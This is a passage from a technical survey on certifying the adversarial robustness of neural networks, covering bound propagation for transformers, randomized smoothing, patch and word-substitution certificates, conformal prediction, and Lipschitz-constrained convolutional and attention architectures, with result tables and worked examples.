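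A useful answer to how large a transformer can be verified has to include the number of free inputs and the radius. In exact arithmetic, bound propagation can prove any correctly classified input safe, in a network of any size, if the radius is small enough and the input isn't exactly on the boundary between two classes. A large parameter count is therefore impressive only if the radius is large enough to matter in practice.

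### Memory

Even when the bounds would be tight enough, computing them may require more memory than the machine has. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify GPU memory as the practical limit on bound propagation. Standard implementations of interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and bounding-line coefficients on a single GPU.

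The coefficients take up more memory. To bound every value in one layer in terms of an earlier layer, CROWN needs a matrix with a row for each value in the later layer and a column for each value in the earlier one. A layer of ViT-B has 196 patches with 768 numbers each, or about 150,000 values. A full matrix between two such layers has about 23 billion entries and takes up 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The largest graphics processor available in the contest has 24 gigabytes of memory.

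Verifying a convolutional network of similar width takes much less memory in the early layers. Each value depends only on a small window of the layer before, so nearly all the matrix entries are zero and the tool doesn't need to store them. After a single attention layer, every value can depend on every token, and the matrix is full. A tool can compute it a few rows at a time, which saves memory but takes longer.

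Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to α,β-CROWN and the library it uses. In tensor parallelism, each processor holds a slice of every matrix and computes its part of the result. In fully sharded data parallelism, each processor stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest only when it needs them. Both techniques let a verifier handle larger networks, but they don't tighten the bounds. Even with unlimited memory, a verifier might finish the computation for a deep transformer and return a bound too loose to be useful.

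### Recurrent networks and text

Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmarks that contain a recurrent network, although several of the tools can process them. In safeNLP, the only language benchmark among those described, tools verify a ReLU classifier of about 4,000 parameters but not the transformer that encodes the sentences. The evidence for recurrent networks and for text comes from separate papers.

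Certified training also works for text if the allowed word substitutions are expressed as intervals. Each coordinate of a word's vector becomes an interval from the lowest to the highest value that the coordinate takes among the word and its permitted substitutes. With vectors of 300 numbers, the earlier 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word needs only 12,000 numbers, and a single pass of interval bounds covers all 10¹⁹ versions of it. But the intervals also include many points that aren't words. If a word has the vector (0, 1) and its only substitute has (1, 0), the intervals also contain (0, 0) and (1, 1). An ordinary network may well fail somewhere in this larger set, so researchers train the network to keep the bounds tight, as with the CNN-7.

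Several papers that Ladner and colleagues cite take up this problem. In 2019, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used interval bounds to verify robustness to symbol substitutions, and Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues certified models against word substitutions. In 2021, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni certified LSTMs against "programmable transformations", rewriting rules that the user specifies. Xu, Shi and colleagues published auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses, in 2020. It computes linear bounds for convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, so a researcher can apply the same method to an LSTM and a transformer without writing a new verifier for each.

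According to the safeNLP paper, researchers had never agreed on a benchmark for verifying language models. Most used the IMDB film reviews, but they combined different ways of embedding sentences, generating perturbations and training the classifier, which made their results hard to compare. Comparing an LSTM's certified accuracy in one paper with a transformer's in another therefore can't show which architecture is easier to verify.

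The perturbation radius also matters for generative language models. Ataei's bounds on single heads of the smallest GPT-2 were already loose when each token's vector could move by 1% of its length, and certifying the whole model would require propagating bounds through every layer.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with CORA, a zonotope-based tool that competed in the contest but not on its ViT benchmark. At each elementwise nonlinear layer, CORA replaces the function with a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. Duong and Nguyen, the NeuralSAT team, worked with Le on *ZonoGPT* (2026), which they proposed as a step towards a kind of set designed for bounding large GPT models.

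## Which guarantees do not depend on the architecture?

Verifiers that track bounds through every layer have difficulty with attention. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because it only runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and counts the answers, so the same proof covers a convolutional network, an LSTM or a transformer of any size. Researchers have used it to certify the ImageNet predictions of a transformer with 305 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification contest. However, the guarantee applies to the most common answer across the noisy copies rather than to the network itself, and it holds only with a stated probability.

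### Noise, votes and a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. Start with any classifier f. To classify an image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, run f, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would choose most often over infinitely many repetitions. If f chooses that class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

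$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier that loses the most votes from this shift, among all those that start with 99%, has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The cloud's centre is 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary, and the shift brings it closer by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The vote share falls to Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half at ‖δ‖ = 1.16. Because this is the worst case for any classifier with the same starting share, the proof does not depend on what is inside f.

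Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same votes. One used differential privacy, which limits how much an output can depend on any one part of the input. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) shows how much the choice of proof still matters. It compares two defences that use the same small ViT and have almost equal accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10 (81.6% and 81.1%). At a radius of 0.05, Gaussian smoothing certified 75.8% of images and the differential-privacy defence 51.7%.

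Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its vote share that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If 99,000 of these vote for the class, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius 1.15. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound is only 0.976 and the radius 0.99. Even a unanimous vote certifies a limited radius:

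| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest radius | For σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Ten times as much computation adds little to the radius. Raising σ adds more, but it also destroys detail in the image, so f makes more mistakes and p falls.

Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker inside the certified radius can't change the winner, but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention.

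### Do transformers cope better with noise?

The formula has no term for the architecture, but p depends on how well f classifies noisy images, and ordinary networks classify them poorly. With noise of σ = 0.25, Shao and colleagues measured 5.0% accuracy for ViT-S/16 and 6.0% for ResNets. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The theorem still applies because f can be the denoiser and classifier combined.

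Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each of several published ImageNet classifiers. The denoisers raised accuracy under noise to 64.8% for ViT-S/16 and 47.8% for ResNets. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.25.

| Classifier | Type | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | transformer | 63.2% | 50.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | transformer | 63.5% | 44.8% |
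| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 59.4% | 39.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 51.6% | 34.8% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | transformer that first merges neighbouring tokens | 40.4% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 37.7% | 19.6% |

DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 18 points in certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Both were trained only on ImageNet, so extra images can't explain the gap, but their different training recipes might. ConvNeXt, a more modern CNN, is only five points behind ViT-S/16. Its certified accuracies at every radius are whole multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that they were measured on 250 images. If so, the sampling error is about three points.

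*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports a better experiment, with a diffusion model as the denoiser. These image generators learn to remove noise of every strength, and this broad training helps. With noise of σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a ViT classified 72.3% of images correctly after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, compared with 60.1% after a model trained only on noise of that strength. One denoising step worked better than the usual many random steps, which tend to add details that weren't in the original.

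The next experiment compared an 87-million-parameter ViT pretrained on 14 million images with a 36-million-parameter ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, using the same denoiser for both. The table gives their certified accuracy.

| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| ViT | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
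| ResNet, fine-tuned on denoised images | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the ViT leads the CNN by five to seven points. After fine-tuning, its lead shrinks to two or three points at the smaller radii, and it trails by about one point at the larger radii, although it is more than twice the CNN's size and had far more training data. So most of the ViT's advantage came from better handling of the slightly unnatural images that a denoiser produces, which a CNN can learn with a little extra training.

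### Large transformers on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-L, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer. They certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. They hadn't trained either network for robustness.

Two methods from 2025 improve on this approach. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) trains a single ViT to classify noisy images directly, by teaching it to represent an image in the same way at neighbouring noise levels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) keeps the diffusion model and applies adversarial training to the noise, by searching for noise that the denoiser removes badly and training the classifier on the results.

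| Method | Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT-L | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | ViT | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2, 87 million parameters | 74% | 64% | 56% | 100 |

The highest figures come from only 100 images, so each has a sampling error of four to five points. On those images, Carlini's method with ordinary fine-tuning reached 68%, 59% and 49%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Lei and colleagues re-ran Carlini's method with a ViT about the same size as their smaller model, and it reached 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0, below their own 62.6% and 45.2%. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*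 (2024) also reports the best results of any denoised-smoothing method at every radius, so it is unclear which method is best.

A row in such a table can combine results from different classifiers. Carlini's 71.1% comes from σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, and the 54.3% comes from σ = 0.5. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let a second network choose σ for each image. The certificate remains valid if that choice stays the same within the radius, and they prove that it does by smoothing the second network as well. Their combined classifier certified 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. At those radii, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 47.8% and 24.0%. So on ImageNet the method's results fell between those of the two fixed noise levels at both radii. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking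 language.

### Is the radius large enough to matter?

These radii are small for a large image. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 image, moves each value by about a third of one colour step on the 0–255 scale. A guarantee that covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255, the usual test for adversarially trained networks, would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1.

Cohen and colleagues answer the worry that smoothing must get worse on larger images by pointing out that larger images tolerate more noise. If each side of an image becomes four times as long, averaging blocks of 16 values recovers the small image and divides the noise by four, so σ and the radius can both be four times as large. The ℓ2 length of a fixed change to every value also grows fourfold, so the protection per colour value stays the same as resolution rises, but this doesn't make the protection large.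 The experiments above used σ of at most 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so they didn't use the extra noise that ImageNet's larger images can tolerate.

The radius formula can't be improved when only the vote share is known about f, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond that radius. Certifying a larger radius requires more information, such as the votes under a second kind of noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses this approach.

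### Cost and the chance of error

*LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic guarantees, objects that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses.

The chance of error is the easier problem to fix. When the vote is unanimous, cutting this chance from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. With 100,000 copies, the same reduction lowers the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The chance of error never reaches zero, but it can become smaller than the risk of a bug in a deterministic verifier.

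Computing time is harder to reduce without weakening the proof. Lei and colleagues reduced it by using a smaller model, which made each pass faster. On one graphics processor, their model needed 6 seconds per image for 10,000 copies, compared with nearly 4 minutes for Carlini's method and 52 minutes for a method that denoises in several steps and repeats the process. The theorem still applies because they changed only the network.

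Other methods avoid most of the passes. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near the image by a linear function, calculate how noise would spread through it, and sample from the resulting distribution. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their confidence interval covers only the sampling error within that approximation. If the real network responds to noise differently, the true vote share may be below the bound, so the guarantee is weaker than one from counting the network's own votes. *RRISE* (2026) trains a surrogate that estimates the radius in one pass, which is worthwhile when many inputs share the same network and noise level.

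### Patches, where the tokens help

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness only within ℓ2 balls. Defending against other attacks requires other kinds of randomness. For an adversarial patch, the defence hides most of the image instead of adding noise. The classifier makes a prediction from one narrow vertical strip at a time, and a vote over these predictions determines the final label.

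For example, a 224×224 image can be covered by 28 strips, each 19 pixels wide, that start every 8 pixels and wrap around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide, covering 2% of the image, overlaps at most 7 strips wherever it is placed. It can switch each of their votes from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 14 votes, no such patch can change the result, so a vote of 22 to 3 is certified. The guarantee is deterministic rather than probabilistic because the procedure classifies every strip.

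A convolutional network takes a complete image as input, so it processes all the blank pixels around each strip. A ViT can drop the blank tokens because the remaining ones keep their position vectors. In the example, each strip touches 2 of the 14 columns of patches, which leaves 28 of the 196 tokens. The 28 strips together contain 784 tokens, only four times as many as one whole image, and the attention layers compare fewer pairs of tokens across all the strips than in one pass over the whole image.

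*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that ViTs used in this way have much higher certified robustness than earlier defences and accuracy on unaltered images comparable to that of undefended models. Dropping tokens and using a faster voting procedure made them up to a hundred times as fast as earlier smoothing defences, though they still took two to five times as long as an ordinary ResNet. The division into tokens, which lets a single patch capture a ViT's attention, also lets the model skip most of the image and so reduces computation. The certificate assumes that the attacker uses a single patch whose maximum size is known.

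### Random synonyms

For text, the noise can be random word substitutions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from that word's list of neighbours, classifies the result, and repeats. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for an LSTM as well as for BERT.

When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the synonym has its own list, which usually overlaps with the original word's list. If the lists are equally long and share a fraction q of their entries, the random text after the swap has the same distribution as before in a fraction q of cases. After R swaps, the winner's vote share can fall by at most

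$$1-q_1q_2\cdots q_R.$$

Suppose each pair of lists shares nine words out of ten and the correct label, one of two, gets 95% of the votes. One swap can lower that share by up to 10 points, five by up to 41 and six by up to 47. The correct label therefore keeps at least 54% after five swaps and still wins, but six swaps could leave it with 48%. If all the synonyms in a group have the same list, the overlap is complete (q = 1) and no number of swaps changes the vote.

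The guarantee covers only substitutions on the lists, not typing errors or rephrased sentences. It also assumes that the substitutes keep the meaning, which is less likely with longer lists. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to reordering, inserting and deleting words, with a different kind of noise for each. A certificate for one of these operations does not cover the others.

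### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction also treats the network as a black box, but its guarantee covers a random input rather than the worst one. Suppose an engineer draws 999 random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network and records how far each output is from a reference value chosen beforehand. If a new input is drawn the same way, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so with probability at least 99% it is no larger than the 990th smallest recorded distance. A data-driven verifier can use this distance to draw a region around the outputs of a network of any size, without knowing how the inputs are distributed.

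The calculation requires the new input to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker violates this requirement by choosing the input. Consider a classifier with a flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from an image. If every colour value moves up or down at random by 8/255, the image typically moves about 0.03 towards or away from the boundary. A random change would have to be 16 standard deviations from the average to cross the boundary, so random sampling would practically never find an error. But an attacker who chooses whether each value goes up or down can cross it easily.

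Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it protects against inputs chosen by an attacker because it replaces the classifier with one whose vote share changes only gradually as the image changes. The votes at one image therefore limit how much the votes can differ at any nearby image. An ordinary network has no such limit, so its answer can change anywhere between two samples.

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) combines conformal prediction with randomized smoothing. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It keeps every label whose error score is below a threshold set on held-out images. If the score is between 0 and 1, it can be averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and transformed by Φ⁻¹. An attacker who changes the image by δ can then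 change the result by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Using this result as the score and raising the threshold by the largest possible change preserves the 90% guarantee under attack, apart from the error in estimating the average. For example, the threshold rises by 0.5 when ‖δ‖ is at most 0.25 and σ is 0.5. The higher threshold makes the sets larger, and the images must still be exchangeable with the held-out ones before the attacker alters them.

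## Can a transformer be redesigned so that guarantees come more easily?

Randomized smoothing works because averaging over noise makes the vote share change slowly as the input changes. Designers can also build this property into a network's layers. The largest such network has 2 billion parameters and certifies an image in a single pass, with no sampling error, but it doesn't use attention. Standard attention can magnify a small change without limit. Transformers redesigned to prevent this have so far either lost much of their accuracy or kept it but had guarantees too weak to use.

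### A certificate from one number

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a network's Lipschitz constant L gives a certificate. Let M be the margin, the highest class score minus the second highest. Then no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the predicted class. An input change of length r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and its rival rises by equal amounts, which costs √2 times the length of the movement.

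If the scores are 2.1, 1.6 and 0.4 and L is 1, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.35. If L is 100, the same scores give a certified radius of only 0.0035, so a large margin means little by itself. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 and a certified radius of 0.24.

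Bound propagation analyses a network around one input at a time, whereas the Lipschitz constant L covers every input. The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' constants. Twenty layers that can each double a change give a bound of about a million. The true constant may be much smaller, because the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer does. But if every layer has a constant of 1, the product is 1 at any depth.

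### Convolutions that preserve length

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Dividing the matrix by that value brings the constant down to 1, but it also shrinks every other direction, and over many layers the margins shrink too. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. One way to get an orthogonal matrix is to compute exp(θ − θᵀ) from any square matrix θ. For a 2×2 matrix, the result is a rotation.

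A convolution is linear, so the same approach works. The Fourier transform splits it into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and if each of these preserves length, so does the whole convolution. Among the nonlinear steps, a ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but erases negative values, whereas sorting pairs of numbers or taking absolute values preserves length. The training loss pushes the margin on each image above √2·L·ε for the desired radius ε, because tiny margins give tiny certified radii even when L = 1.

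*LipNeXt* drops the convolutions as well. It proves that a filter acting on one channel of an image whose edges wrap around preserves length only if it has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. The table compares its results with those of earlier convolutional networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

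| Data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
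| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but is only half a point ahead of the BRONet version trained with synthetic images. The radius is also small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about two thirds of one step.

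Certified accuracy drops quickly at larger radii. At a radius of 108/255, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images. That radius covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 1.95/255. The small CNN-7 from the verification contest reached 66.0% at 2/255, but the comparison favours it because it does not have to withstand larger changes concentrated in a few pixels. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues' smoothed transformer. Smoothing can use any pretrained model, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet.

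These certificates depend on computing L correctly. Brau and colleagues note that the usual iterative method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

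### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant L if tokens can be arbitrarily large. A simple example uses three single-number tokens, 0, t and −t, where the score of a pair is their product and each token's value is the token itself. The first token is zero, so all its scores are zero and its output is the average of the three tokens, which is also zero.

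Now move the first token slightly. Its scores with t and −t change in opposite directions, at a rate proportional to t, and the weight that shifts between them moves the output by an amount that is again proportional to t. The slope at zero is

$$\frac{2t^2}{3}+\frac13,$$

where the first term is the variance of the three tokens. For t = 1 the slope is 1, for t = 10 it is 67 and for t = 100 it is 6,667. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. A convolution can't behave like this because its weights don't depend on the input.

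Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between the query and the key. The same matrix must also produce the queries and keys, otherwise L2 attention has no finite Lipschitz constant L either. In the example, a token at distance t gets a weight proportional to e^(−t²), which shrinks much faster than t² grows, so the variance under these weights is at most 0.47 for every t. For n tokens, the bound on L grows roughly as log n in the ℓ∞ norm and as √n·log n in the ℓ2 norm.

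The models lost little accuracy on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, where they predicted one character at a time. The table shows the test loss (lower is better) with a fixed learning rate. For the last row, Kim and colleagues also divided each attention layer by the bound on its constant, so that the constant is at most 1.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
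| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2, same matrix for queries and keys | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

Dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers in this setting, while both L2 versions trained with 18. The aim was to make the layers invertible, though, not to certify predictions. With the residual connection, even a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double a change in its input. Sixteen such layers could therefore multiply the change by up to 65,536, before counting the rest of the network.

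### Bounds for tokens of limited length

Pixels have a limited range, and layer normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter attention, so the unbounded case doesn't arise in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bounded the constant of one head when each of n tokens has length at most R:

$$L \;\le\; \sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here W_V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices and the division by √d. Suppose n is 196, as in a standard ViT, and both norms are 1. With R = 1 the bound is 54. But layer normalization with a gain of 1 gives a 768-dimensional vector a length of 27.7, and with R = 27.7 the bound is about 37,000. Multiplying this bound over twelve layers gives roughly 10⁵⁵.

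The growth with √n can actually occur. If every token puts all its attention on the same token, moving that token by δ moves all n outputs by δ, a total distance of √n·δ. The single-token attacks on ViTs create this situation. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for BERT and GPT-2 on which the measured sensitivity grew as √n. On ordinary text, BERT's sensitivity grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n, so doubling the length of the text raised it by about 19% rather than 41%.

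Dividing a head's output by its bound would bring its constant down to 1. For text, dividing by a bound that holds at every length would drastically weaken the head on short inputs. The division is more practical for a ViT, which has a fixed number of tokens, but at R = 27.7 it would leave the head with almost no influence.

### Bounds that depend on where a head attends

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, obtained tighter bounds by using the attention weights at a particular input. Their bound on a head's sensitivity is

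$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i g(p_i)\Big),\qquad g(p)=p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big),$$

where X contains the tokens, P contains all the attention weights, p_i is the row of weights for token i, and p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two largest weights in a row. The function g limits how strongly the weights react to a change in the scores.

| Attention weights | g |
|---|---|
| all on one token | 0 |
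| 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens | 0.18 |
| half each on two tokens | 0.5 |
| even over 10 tokens | 0.1 |
| even over 196 tokens | 0.005 |

An attention head is most sensitive when its weight is split evenly between two tokens. When all the weight is on one token, g is zero, but if that token is the same for every query, ‖P‖ reaches √n, which is 14 for 196 tokens. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for a large ViT.

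However, sensitivity at one input doesn't certify robustness around it, because an attacker who perturbs the tokens also changes the attention weights, perhaps from 0.9 and 0.1 towards an even split. A proof would need the largest value of the bound anywhere within the radius.

Yudin and colleagues instead used g as a training penalty. Their regularizer, JaSMin, adds the logarithm of the largest g in each head to the loss, which pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread. A second version compares the largest weights with the k-th largest and favours an even spread over at least k tokens. On CIFAR-100, the first version lowered ViT-B's ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8% and raised its accuracy under a four-step PGD attack at 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%. Under a short version of AutoAttack at 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

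Part of the gain under PGD may come from weaker gradients rather than real robustness. Yudin and colleagues show that the gradients for the query and key matrices shrink as attention approaches either extreme. They report no certified accuracy.

### Transformers trained with a limit on L

LipsFormer (Qi et al., 2023) replaces every part of a transformer that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. As Brau and colleagues describe it, cosine similarity replaces the dot product, the normalization only subtracts the mean, and small weights scale down what each block adds to its input. But LipsFormer doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, so the product of their constants can grow large.

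Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, added that limit by capping the largest singular value of every weight matrix after each training step. They also removed layer normalization, divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output. The sum of two maps with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have a constant of 2, but a weighted average of them has a constant of at most 1.

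They tested language models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The table gives the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Cap on the weights | Bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

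A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful, since with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be around 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can store. The true constant is probably much smaller, because the largest activation observed in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, but nobody can certify a prediction from that observation.

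Even the bound of 10 is too large for word substitutions. Newhouse and colleagues measure the length of a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and cap word vectors at length 1. Two unrelated words are up to about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows a swap to move the output by 14, while the output's length is at most about 8.

Limiting L hurts performance less on smaller tasks. On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with L below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a larger standard model, though the standard model may not have been well tuned. Limiting the weights was also much easier in networks without attention. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with limited weights reached 45% accuracy with a bound of 15, while one trained in the usual way reached the same accuracy with a bound of 7,619. The network with the lower bound also withstood larger attacks.

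Theory suggests that a transformer can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still be useful. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) introduces an attention layer that takes a short downhill step on a convex function of the querying token. Such a step never moves two points further apart, so the layer's constant is 1 if the other tokens stay fixed. The paper proves that networks of these layers can approximate any function with the same property on bounded inputs. But an attacker on an image changes all the tokens together, and the layer's constant for changes to the other tokens is finite but not necessarily 1.

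Furuya and colleagues mention another 2026 design, whose self-attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and several vision transformers that control their Lipschitz constants for certification. One of these, LipShiFT (2025), replaces attention with shifts, according to Yudin and colleagues, much as LipNeXt does. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

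### Replacing one part at a time

A designer can also keep dot-product attention and change only the parts that a verifier handles worst. Layer normalization is the most obvious candidate. With a typical constant of 10⁻⁵ under the square root, it can magnify a change to a vector whose entries are nearly equal by a factor of 316. A 12-block transformer has 24 such steps, two per block, and their worst-case factors multiply to about 10⁶⁰.

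Shi and colleagues' small text models lost little accuracy without the division in layer normalization and were much easier to certify. The vision transformers in the verification contest also avoid this division. Removing normalization was harder at 145 million parameters, where Newhouse and colleagues' model diverged in training until they capped the weights. Normalization also limits the length R of the tokens entering attention, so a designer who removes it has to bound R layer by layer.

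Replacing GELU with ReLU gives the verifier a piecewise linear function and lowers the maximum slope from 1.129 to 1, which compounds to a factor of about 4.3 over twelve layers. Newhouse and colleagues instead divided GELU by 1.129, which lowers the maximum slope to 1 but doesn't make the function piecewise linear. Switching to ReLU may make adversarial training less effective, though, since Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 was clearly less robust with ReLU.

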